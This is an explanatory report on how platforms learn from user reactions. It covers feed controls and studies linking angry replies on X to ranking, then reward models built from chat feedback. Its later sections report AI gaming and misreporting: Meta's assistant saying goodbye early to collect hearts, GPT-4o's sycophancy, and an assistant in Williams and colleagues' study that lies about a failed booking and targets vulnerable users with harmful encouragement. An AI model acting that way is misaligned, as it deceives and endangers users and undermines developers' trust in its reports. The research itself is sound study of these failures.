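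A written request can identify its target much more clearly than a button press, but it doesn't settle how long the effect should last. Facebook's "Not interested" button shows the problem. Facebook launched it in 2022 as "Show less" and had renamed it by March 2025, according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). The new name sounds more like a lasting judgment than the old one, which suited a temporary drop in a post's ranking score. Interests that users add to "Your Algorithm" also get extra weight only temporarily, according to Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026).

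Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, asks what should happen when an instruction conflicts with later behaviour. In his example, someone spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it. The friend's results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. If the person asks it to stop and then opens one related article, the system has to decide whether the request still stands.

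Meta's systems handle this differently. According to Trattner, Facebook combines written instructions with its existing signals, so enough later viewing could presumably outweigh a request. In the Instagram system that Guo and colleagues describe, an interest the user removes stays off the list until the user restores it.

Trattner argues that an explicit removal or pause should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. He would let a softer "show less" adapt to later behaviour if the platform makes the difference clear. He also wants users to be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, and to know what will replace it.

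His proposal would protect the person trying to stop gambling while allowing people to change their minds. Its main drawback is that people who forget they excluded a topic never learn what they are missing. A reminder when the period ends would help, but it could tempt someone who is avoiding betting.

European law doesn't yet require platforms to give users' instructions lasting effect. Trattner explains that the Digital Services Act makes platforms disclose how users can influence recommendations, and requires the largest ones to offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

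The audits of TikTok and YouTube tested skips and buttons, not written requests. A month after Facebook added its chatbot prompt, Trattner wrote that the next step was to test corrections over time, so there were probably no outside audits of the new controls yet. *Shape Your Feed* reports fewer dislikes in Meta's own trial of written profiles, but it does not report how much later viewing would override a request.

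Cloned accounts would suit such a test, if researchers could adapt the technique to Meta's apps. They could have several clones submit the same written request to stop seeing betting videos, then have each clone watch a different number of them, such as none, one, five or twenty. The clone that watched none would show whether the effect of a request fades by itself, which the TikTok audit left open. The others would show how much watching it takes to override the request. The researchers would also need clones that made no request, because a topic can disappear from a feed without one.

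## Surveys paired with feeds: aversion counted as interest

The audits of TikTok and YouTube tested what happens when people tell a platform to show them less of something. People also object to posts by replying to them, and X's ranking formula adds points for a predicted reply, whatever its tone. Researchers have studied whether this fills feeds with posts people don't want by collecting people's feeds and asking the same people what they value or would like to see.

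### Whose values the feed promotes

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 active X users in the United States for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). The sample was matched to the national population on ethnicity, gender and partisanship. In September and October 2024, a browser extension collected posts from each person's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and from the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks. Participants also filled in a questionnaire on the 19 basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition and achievement.

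A language model estimated how strongly each post expressed each value. The researchers then worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed, an effect they call amplification. The table gives their estimates for four groups of values. A positive number means the algorithm favoured posts expressing those values. "Conservation" here means preserving the social order, not nature.

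| Group of values | Examples | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Tradition, following rules, security | +0.133 |
| Openness to change | Independent thought, novelty | +0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, protecting nature | −0.054 |

To compare these results with what each person cares about, Epstein and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. If d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values, then, when there are no ties,

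ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here is an invented example with five values:

| Value | User's rank | Rank by amplification | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Protecting nature | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Independent thought | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Security | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Tradition | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 24, so ρ = 1 − 144/120 = −0.2. The feed favours security over the values this user ranks highest, but the mismatch is weak because two of the five values differ by only one place between the two rankings.

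In the study, people's values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.150 with the values the algorithm amplified. People mostly followed accounts that matched their values, but the algorithm's selection from those accounts went slightly against them. The −0.150 average has a narrow 95% confidence interval (−0.169 to −0.132), but individuals varied a lot. With 715 participants, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.25, which would mean roughly a quarter of them had a positive correlation.

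The value labels are less certain than these intervals suggest. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), which describes the labelling method, reports that 1,079 people gave 32,370 ratings of posts from X and often disagreed. For example, everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" thought it expressed concern for others, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. The researchers therefore adjusted the model's labels to each person, using a few of that person's own ratings. People agreed with the adjusted labels more than they agreed with one another.

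Even a perfect label would not show whether someone liked a post. Two people who both care about security may want opposite laws on guns, and each may be infuriated by the other's posts. The study would count each person's posts as matching the other's values.

The amplification measure also leaves out posts from strangers, which can make up most of a For You feed. When three users checked their feeds in early 2026, only 5% to 16% of the posts came from accounts they followed, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *twitter thoughts for you* (2026). If strangers post more ragebait than the accounts people choose to follow, the study may understate the problem.

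### The partisan gap

The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). A preregistered replication also found a significant gap. Its figure was −0.199 for Democrats but +0.037 for Republicans. The evidence that the algorithm works against Democrats' values is therefore stronger than the evidence that it works against everyone's.

In an article reposted by Stuff, three of the researchers write that amplified content is more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. That ratio means little because the Republican figure is so close to zero. In the replication, the two figures have opposite signs.

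Users partly noticed the difference. When the researchers asked them which values they thought the algorithm amplified, Republicans' answers had a correlation of 0.162 with their own values, and Democrats' answers had a correlation of 0.031 with theirs. Both groups thought the feed was closer to their values than it was.

X could produce this gap without treating the parties differently. If the algorithm promoted tradition and rule-following equally for everyone, its feeds would suit people who rank those values highly, who may more often be Republicans. Epstein and colleagues also found that the total likes, reposts and replies a post received from all users matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. An algorithm that learned from overall popularity could therefore favour Republicans' values even if Democrats wrote no angry replies.

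### How angry replies could change a feed

The researchers suspect that replies explain part of the mismatch. For 24 hours after collecting the feeds, they recorded what people liked, reposted and replied to, and compared the values in those posts with each person's own.

| Behaviour | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
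| Like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reply | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the table does not support this for likes or reposts. Only Democrats' replies had a negative correlation, and it was small.

Replies made up just 6.8% of these interactions, but they may have had far more influence than that on the ranking. The paper cites Twitter's 2023 code, which weighted a predicted reply at 13.5, or 27 times as much as a predicted like. With those weights, and if X's predictions matched how often people acted, the replies in every 100 interactions would have added 6.8 × 13.5 = 92 points to posts' scores. The other 93 interactions would have added 47 points if all were likes and 93 if all were reposts,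 so replies would have supplied between half and two-thirds of the points from these three actions. With the weights X published in August 2026, the share would be between 27% and 42%. Nobody outside X knows the weights for autumn 2024, when the study took place.

Under the proposed mechanism, a user who cares about protecting nature might reply to criticise a post mocking a climate protest. X logs a reply, and its model raises its estimate of the chance that this user will reply to similar posts. With the 2023 weights, a two-percentage-point rise in that estimate adds as much to a post's score as a 54-point rise in the estimated chance of a like. Similar posts move up the feed, the user objects to some of them, and those replies raise the estimate further.

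The model correctly predicts each time that the user will reply, but the ranking formula wrongly treats the reply as a sign that the user wanted the post. More accurate predictions of replies would make the system more efficient at finding posts that infuriate the user.

Such a loop can die out or grow. Suppose each angry reply adds five provocative posts to the feed. If the user replies to one in ten of them, each reply leads to half a reply on average, and the first reply causes about one extra reply in total. If the user replies to one in four, each reply leads to 1.25 more on average, and the number grows until the feed runs out of such posts or the user stops replying.

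Epstein and colleagues write of "runaway feedback loops", but their study can't show which of these happens, or whether replies change the feed at all. The replies came after the feeds they are meant to explain, so the argument assumes that people had replied in the same way before. The sample is also tiny, with 961 interactions from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of these, or about 65, divided among people of different parties. The comparison concerns the values in the original posts, so it doesn't show how many of the replies were hostile.

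The paper acknowledges that future work must test the mechanism causally and with more data. One way would be to compare cloned accounts that differ only in whether they reply, though this would mean sending hostile replies to real people.

### X's reported fix

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since supported part of the explanation in a post responding to the study, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of ragebait in people's feeds, and that X knew "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". He said that in July 2026 X multiplied the effect of this prediction by 15 for posts from friends, and that this reduced ragebait by about 90%.

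Bier's account of the cause is valuable because X can see how its model responds to replies and outsiders can't. But it describes X's recent system, which may not be the one that ranked feeds in 2024. The size of the reduction is only his claim. In his statement he doesn't define ragebait or give any data, and X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment.

The boost is probably a change that Bier announced on 13 July. According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), he said X had noticed missing data about mutual follows (pairs of users who follow each other). Without the data, people saw fewer replies from friends, and the reply section felt like a "battleground". By early December, according to Mick, a predicted reply between mutual followers was worth 20 points.

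With a 15-fold boost, a friend's post with a 1% chance of a reply gets as many points for replies as a stranger's post with a 15% chance. The boost would push many provocative posts from strangers down the feed, but it would also raise a friend's post that the user wants to argue with.

Mowshowitz compared his own feed before and after the July change. Accounts he followed supplied 27% of the posts in April and 37% of the first 300 posts after the change. If posts from those accounts replaced posts from strangers, that ten-point increase could explain a 90% fall in ragebait only if ragebait had made up at most about 11% of his feed and almost nothing else had disappeared. He thought the feed had become much better, but the reporter who covered the study for Engadget in August still described an endless stream of right-leaning trolls. These are two individual feeds, so they are weak evidence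 about the average user's.

Mowshowitz proposes a more direct solution, in which X's language model, Grok, reads each reply and judges whether the person replying is glad the original post exists. X could then penalise posts that draw unhappy replies, or at least reward them less. This would also change writers' incentives. Mowshowitz says his own posts have gone viral only when they were a little toxic and left room for people to tell him he was wrong.

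### An audit that asked about each tweet

A person's general values are only a rough guide to which posts they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked about individual tweets instead. Smitha Milli also led the 2021 study of Twitter notifications that used "See less often" as its anchor.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and covered the page so the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person about each tweet, including who it attacked, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.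 Some people took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 sessions.

The algorithm selected angrier and more hostile tweets. According to an earlier version of the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, 62% of the political tweets it chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility towards their authors' political opponents appeared in 46%, compared with 38%.

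The next table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers usually vary.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, which also made them a little happier (+0.12), so engagement does contain useful information about what people want. Political tweets were the exception, though the difference was modest (−0.18). If the answers followed a bell curve, people would rate a random political tweet from the algorithm below a random chronological one about 55% of the time.

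Political tweets chosen by the algorithm also made people feel worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). These changes may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that compared ranking methods for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between parties.

In this audit, users said on average that they wanted the political tweets the algorithm chose less than the chronological ones, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. This answers one objection to the values study, which is that some people enjoy arguing with their opponents, so an angry reply may be a sign that the feed is working for them. If that were true of most users, they should have said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets at least as much as the chronological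 ones.

The audit does not show that replies were responsible. The algorithm used ten kinds of predicted engagement, and Milli and colleagues compared its final selection with the chronological feed without changing the weights. The algorithm could have selected angrier tweets because they attract retweets or hold people's attention. The average also hides differences between people, and a platform that ignored every angry reply would serve people who enjoy debating worse.

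### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then tried ranking the same tweets by what people said they wanted. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see others like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring of about twenty tweets, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger, sadness and hostility than the algorithm's feed and made readers happier.

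Someone who dislikes a tweet may also be more likely to call it angry, which would exaggerate the improvement. To check for such biases, the researchers had GPT-4 label the tweets too, and its labels gave broadly similar results.

The improvement had a drawback. The new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it included fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People were using their stated preferences to avoid opponents as well as abuse.

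Twitter's algorithm, by contrast, increased the share of political tweets from the reader's opponents from 11% in the chronological feed to 16%, and the share from the reader's own side only from 48% to 50%. Yet people thought worse of their opponents after reading it, so seeing more of the other side isn't necessarily a benefit.

A small change to the method avoided much of this drawback. With only three possible scores, many tweets tie. If a user wants to see 14 of the 20 tweets, for instance, the system has to leave out four that they would welcome. When the researchers broke ties by removing hostile tweets first, the feed satisfied users' preferences equally well, contained much less hostility and did not favour the reader's own side more than the other feeds did. Because every feed came from the same pool of about twenty tweets, half of which the algorithm picked, these results may not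 hold for a platform choosing from thousands. Civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce in the pool.

### Which preferences should count

People may give idealised answers when they describe their values or rate a tweet. Someone may tell a researcher that they care about nature, then scroll past every post about forests to read celebrity gossip. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over survey answers for this reason. By that standard, the mismatch that Epstein and colleagues found might reflect idealised survey answers as much as a faulty feed.

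But people's ideals can still be a good guide to what will leave them satisfied. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on people's actual preferences with ones based on their ideal preferences. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on actual preferences and enjoyed them more. With the ones based on ideal preferences, they felt better off and thought their time better spent, and they were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A platform that measured only clicks and enjoyment would have picked the actual-preference recommendations, even though people were less willing to return for them.

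*Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* suggests that platforms should probably ask people about their preferences in advance and in general terms, because immediate reactions while scrolling reflect habits and biases. Ziv Epstein similarly told 404 Media that stating values requires people to slow down and think about what they care about. But general answers are hard to apply to particular posts. For example, someone who asks for more "caring" may not want to see an appeal for money every morning.

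Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested whether people could recognise a feed built from such answers. In two experiments with 141 and 250 people, they reordered participants' own X feeds by their chosen values and asked which version was the reordered one. People could usually tell, but it became harder as they combined more values. The new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.06. Ignoring ties, this means the two orders ranked a pair of posts the same way about 53% of the time. People can recognise a feed without preferring it, so this result supports the method more than it supports values as the standard.

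More specific choices may help. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that lets users move each of 78 values up or down in their feed's ranking. In an experiment with 257 people, those given the full list expressed what they wanted more precisely than those given a set of values from one theory. With such a tool, or the written requests that Meta now accepts, someone who is tired of hostility can ask for less of it without blocking the people who post it.

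The researchers are wary of giving people exactly what they ask for. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds in which everything matched the user's values would be "a very scary and dark reality", but he guessed that many people want to hear from those they disagree with. That wish may not be among the 19 values. In the article reposted by Stuff, he and two colleagues suggest looking for posts that cross political lines while appealing to something the reader cares about. For example, a conservative who values tradition might welcome a liberal's post about restoring an old church.

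Platforms also have a financial reason to keep counting angry replies, since advertising revenue depends on how much time people spend. That reason may be weaker than it appears. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Twitter that moved hostile political posts down the feed, after which people liked and shared posts as much as before.

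## Chat assistants: reward models built from user behaviour

Misreading a reaction can do wider damage in a chat assistant than in a feed, because training on reactions changes everyone's answers. Chat reactions are also harder to interpret, because most answers have only one reader. Thousands of people may react to a single post in a feed, so one odd reaction matters little there.

### Signs of a rejected answer

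Several things that people do in a chat could mean that they rejected an answer, and each has an innocent explanation too.

| Behaviour | As a rejection | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down | The answer was wrong or unhelpful | The answer was right but unwelcome |
| Asking for a new version | The answer was poor | The user liked the poem and wants another to compare |
| Rephrasing the request | The answer missed the point | The user worded the request badly or changed their mind |
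| Not copying | Nothing was worth keeping | The user only needed to read it |
| Leaving | The user gave up | The user had what they came for |

Leaving a chat is as ambiguous as leaving a web search without clicking. *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's report on its AI characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, counts sending another message within ten minutes as a good sign. But users also send more messages when they have to repeat a question.

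The user's next message can be a clearer signal. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from feedback as it works, uses a model to decide whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. The instructions for that decision exclude sarcasm, hedging, silence, settling for an answer and moving on without comment. They also exclude thanks for the effort, since people often thank an assistant that has failed.

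Dissatisfaction is hard to detect even from the user's own words. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell from users' messages when those users had reported being dissatisfied. The score was roughly the share of flagged messages that came from dissatisfied users, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Flagging at random would score 17.8%, and the best models scored up to 15 points more in English. At about 33%, two flags in three are false alarms, so a developer who treated every flag as a rejection would penalize twice as many acceptable answers as bad ones. Comparing a message with the same user's previous one may help, for example when a chatty person turns curt.

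### Dividing up the uncopied answers

ImplicitRM, Wang and colleagues' method from the theory section, is designed to learn from answers that drew no reaction. It assumes Y = Y* × T, meaning that a user copies an answer (Y) only if they like it (Y*) and decide to respond (T). A user may therefore leave an answer uncopied because they dislike it, because they decide not to respond, or both. The method divides each uncopied answer among these three groups by probability.

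Let p be the model's current estimate that the user likes an answer, and q its estimate that the user is inclined to respond. The probability that an uncopied answer was liked in silence is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

The numerator is the chance that a user likes the answer and does not respond, and the denominator is the chance that the user does not copy the answer, whatever the reason. The other two groups have the same denominator. The table shows the split for two uncopied answers, using invented estimates. The model estimates a 60% chance that the user likes each answer, and an inclination to respond of 90% for the factual answer and 5% for the conversational one.

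| Group | In the log | Factual answer | Conversational answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, inclined to respond | Copied | 0% | 0% |
| Disliked, inclined to respond | Not copied | 78% | 2% |
| Liked, not inclined to respond | Not copied | 13% | 59% |
| Disliked, not inclined to respond | Not copied | 9% | 39% |

The missing copy is strong evidence that the user didn't like the factual answer, leaving only a 13% chance that they did. It is almost no evidence against the conversational answer, since the chance that the user liked it falls only from 60% to 59%. A copied answer belongs entirely to the first group.

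The method then trains both estimates on these shares. If a is the total share of the two "liked" groups and b the total share of the two "inclined to respond" groups, the losses for one answer are

Preference: −a·log p − (1 − a)·log(1 − p)

Propensity: −b·log q − (1 − b)·log(1 − q)

Each loss is smallest when the estimate equals the share, so training moves p towards a and q towards b. The uncopied factual answer lowers p from 60% towards 13%, while the conversational one barely changes it. After each step, the method recalculates the shares from the new estimates and repeats.

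### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that their preference loss is unbiased, or right on average, if the group shares are correct. The proof adds the two "liked" groups together to get the probability that the user liked the answer, given what the log shows. It then averages over copied and uncopied answers to get the overall probability that users like such an answer.

The proof is valid, but the method calculates the group shares from p and q, so the theorem shows that the method has the right target if its estimates are right to begin with. It does not show that training will correct a wrong estimate.

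The theory section's example of an answer that 8% of users copy shows why this matters. Suppose the model starts with p at 80% and q at 10%. An uncopied answer then has a 78% share in the "liked" groups and a copied one has 100%, so the average share is

0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0.78 = 0.80

This equals p, so training leaves the estimate at 80%. If the model starts with p at 10% and q at 80%, an uncopied answer has a share of about 2%, the average is 0.10, and the estimate stays at 10%. The method therefore does not favour either explanation. In practice, one network produces the estimates for all prompts, and patterns across prompts may favour one explanation, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will be the true one.

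The experiments cannot settle the question either, because their feedback was simulated. Wang and colleagues took three public datasets in which people or GPT-4 had rated answers, labelled each answer as liked or disliked by comparing its rating with the median, and then hid some of the likes. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each method's predictions account for.

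| Dataset | Treating every uncopied answer as disliked | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Treating silence as dislike did much worse than ImplicitRM on all three datasets, although a few competing methods did even worse on HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. ImplicitRM's lead over the best alternative was smaller, and other methods had a lower average error on the first two datasets.

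The simulation also leaves out the problem that motivates the method, which is that real users copy factual answers much more readily than conversation. The simulated users' chance of acting depended only on whether they liked the answer, not on the topic of the prompt. They also gave feedback more often than real users do. Even in the sparsest test, the log recorded a tenth of the liked answers, whereas Meta's users put a heart on about one message in a thousand.

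In a final test, Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train assistants to refuse harmful requests. On one safety benchmark, ImplicitRM raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score to 0.88, compared with 0.77 when silence counted as dislike. The users' copying was simulated from labels of how harmful each answer was. A real user who asks for something harmful would probably copy the harmful answer and ignore the refusal, so a reward model trained on that behaviour would learn to favour harmful answers.

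### Hearts as a reward

Han and colleagues at Meta ran into this problem with real users. Their reward model, which predicts whether a message will receive a heart, sometimes gave proper refusals low scores because people rarely react warmly to being refused. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

They chose hearts because there were enough of them to train on, their meaning seemed clear and they correlated with long-term use. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of messages a new user gave a heart on the first day went with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase went with 5% higher odds for a thumbs up and 7% lower odds for a thumbs down, so a thumbs down predicted leaving about as well as a heart predicted staying. These are correlations, and people who already enjoy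 the assistant may give more hearts.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the message with the heart higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. However, it was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and the researchers judged it useful mainly for tone.

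They then trained three versions of the assistant, varying only the weight on hearts and keeping the rewards for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed. The heart counts come from a live experiment in which each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 1,000 messages | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
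| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 28% at the higher weight (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%), but helpfulness fell by 16%. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, and the assistant learned to say goodbye early. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and got a new farewell after each message. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

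The goodbyes explain little of the gain in hearts. If an extra 2.1% of messages contain "bye" and each is twice as likely as average to earn a heart, hearts rise by only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, since the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues don't report whether people who used the new versions were more likely to come back.

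A less visible change was that both versions trained on hearts ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the original. A user who is busy answering a question has little reason to add a heart. When a developer treats a missing heart as failure, an answer that prompted a reply looks the same in the training data as one nobody liked.

### Why Meta stopped short of training on thumbs

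*CharacterFlywheel* describes a similar bias against questions. Its engineers tried predicting five user signals: continuing the chat, a heart, a thumbs up, a thumbs down and written feedback. They kept only continuing and thumbs up, so neither of the two signals they had listed as signs of a poor answer survived. Even the two they kept were unfit for direct training, for four reasons:

- Users often gave no thumbs up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the final answer. The model came to prefer long answers to questions.
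- A thumbs up often came at the end of a chat, where flattery and pleasantries are common, so the model learned to favour them.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The model could predict reactions by recognising the use, without judging the answer.
- The model paid too much attention to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest response.

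The uneven ratios can make a reward model look better than it is. Suppose 80% of reactions in role-play and 40% in image generation are positive, with equal numbers of reactions in the two. A model that always predicts "positive" for role-play and "negative" for images is right 70% of the time without using the content of the answers. An assistant trained to maximise that model's score would get no reward for drawing better pictures, but it might raise its score by turning a request for a picture into role-play.

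A reward model trained on users' conversations can score a chat model highly even when people don't use it more, as happened with version 12 of Meta's chat model. In a live test, version 12 barely changed the number of days on which people used the characters (+0.05%) and reduced how much they did with them by 2.9%. The previous version had raised the same measures by 4.5% and 18.2%. Yet the reward model scored version 12's answers above the old ones 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. Another reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time.

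The engineers concluded that training had pushed the chat model towards answers that the reward model could not judge reliably. Emoji use had also spiked. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions improved engagement again. *CharacterFlywheel* cites the failure as one reason for using signal predictions only to rank candidate answers, but it doesn't report how far version 12 had been trained on those predictions. The failure is therefore better evidence against training too hard on any reward model's scores than against using thumbs in particular.

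Correcting the reward model may not be enough to remove an unwanted behaviour. In another experiment, the engineers deleted all emojis from each answer before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model copied the emojis in earlier turns of its training conversations.

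### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI trained directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o update mentioned in the first section. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

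The update combined a new reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down with other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

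An added reward can make a model favour flattery even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. The main reward scores honest criticism 0.2 points above flattery, and the thumbs reward scores flattery 0.5 points above criticism. If the main reward has a weight of 1, criticism scores higher overall as long as the thumbs reward has a weight below 0.4. At a weight of 0.5, flattery scores higher by 0.05 points. A thumbs down contributes to this as much as a thumbs up, because a user may press it when the criticism is correct but unwelcome.

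OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Its offline tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company sided with the users. OpenAI lists thumbs among the measures it uses in such trials. It was therefore judging the update partly by the same signal it had trained the model to improve, so the trial could not reveal that the signal was misleading.

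OpenAI's account is valuable because only the company could see how it trained the model. But it is an early assessment, and no published experiment removes the thumbs reward while keeping the other changes. The thumbs reward probably contributed, but how much is unknown. The company's first statement, which a user reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), more broadly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

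OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block releases over such problems even when user trials look good. It did not rule out using thumbs ratings again. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Learning to manipulate the people who give feedback

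Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had predicted worse ways of winning approval than flattery. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations, the simulated users rated them, and training made the best-rated behaviour more likely and the worst-rated less likely.

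In one of the four settings, the assistant had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give negative feedback if it told them about the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, acted as if it had never tried to book, or asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In the other settings, it learned to encourage drug use or theft, to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful choice, and to agree with extreme political views.

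In these experiments, every user could be won over in such ways, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy setting so that only 2% of users approved when the assistant encouraged their harmful impulses. The model learned to identify these vulnerable users from background details and encouraged their impulses, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the details did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

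The incentive to single out vulnerable users is small but consistent. For example, ordinary users might approve of sensible advice 80% of the time and harmful encouragement 10% of the time, with those rates reversed for vulnerable users.

| Behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 78.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.4% |
| Harmful encouragement for the vulnerable 2% only | 80.0% |

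A developer watching average approval would see it rise by 1.4 points and might conclude that the assistant had improved slightly. Standard tests would also have missed the problem, since the trained model scored the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language when 2% of users were vulnerable.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the model's benchmark scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about the booking, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect.

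The study's main weakness is that all its feedback came from simulated users, who rated conversations far more readily than people do. If 2% of users are vulnerable and react to one message in a thousand, 100,000 messages contain about two reactions from them. A developer might need a very large log before a model could learn the pattern, though the largest services have logs that size. The researchers also used small models from 2024, and they note that better training methods would probably make manipulation more effective.

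Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. A user's chat reveals a lot about them, and an assistant can use those details both to tailor its answers and to find the user's weaknesses.

### Complaints in the user's own words

A written complaint contains information that a thumbs down lacks. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for complaints in two public collections of chats. One came from people comparing anonymous models, and the other from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. They counted four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing out a mistake and explaining how to fix it, and asking for something the answer left out.

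In 109 hand-labelled conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. People who got a good answer at once had no reason to continue, so these results don't mean that most users were unhappy. Automatic labelling was much less reliable. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

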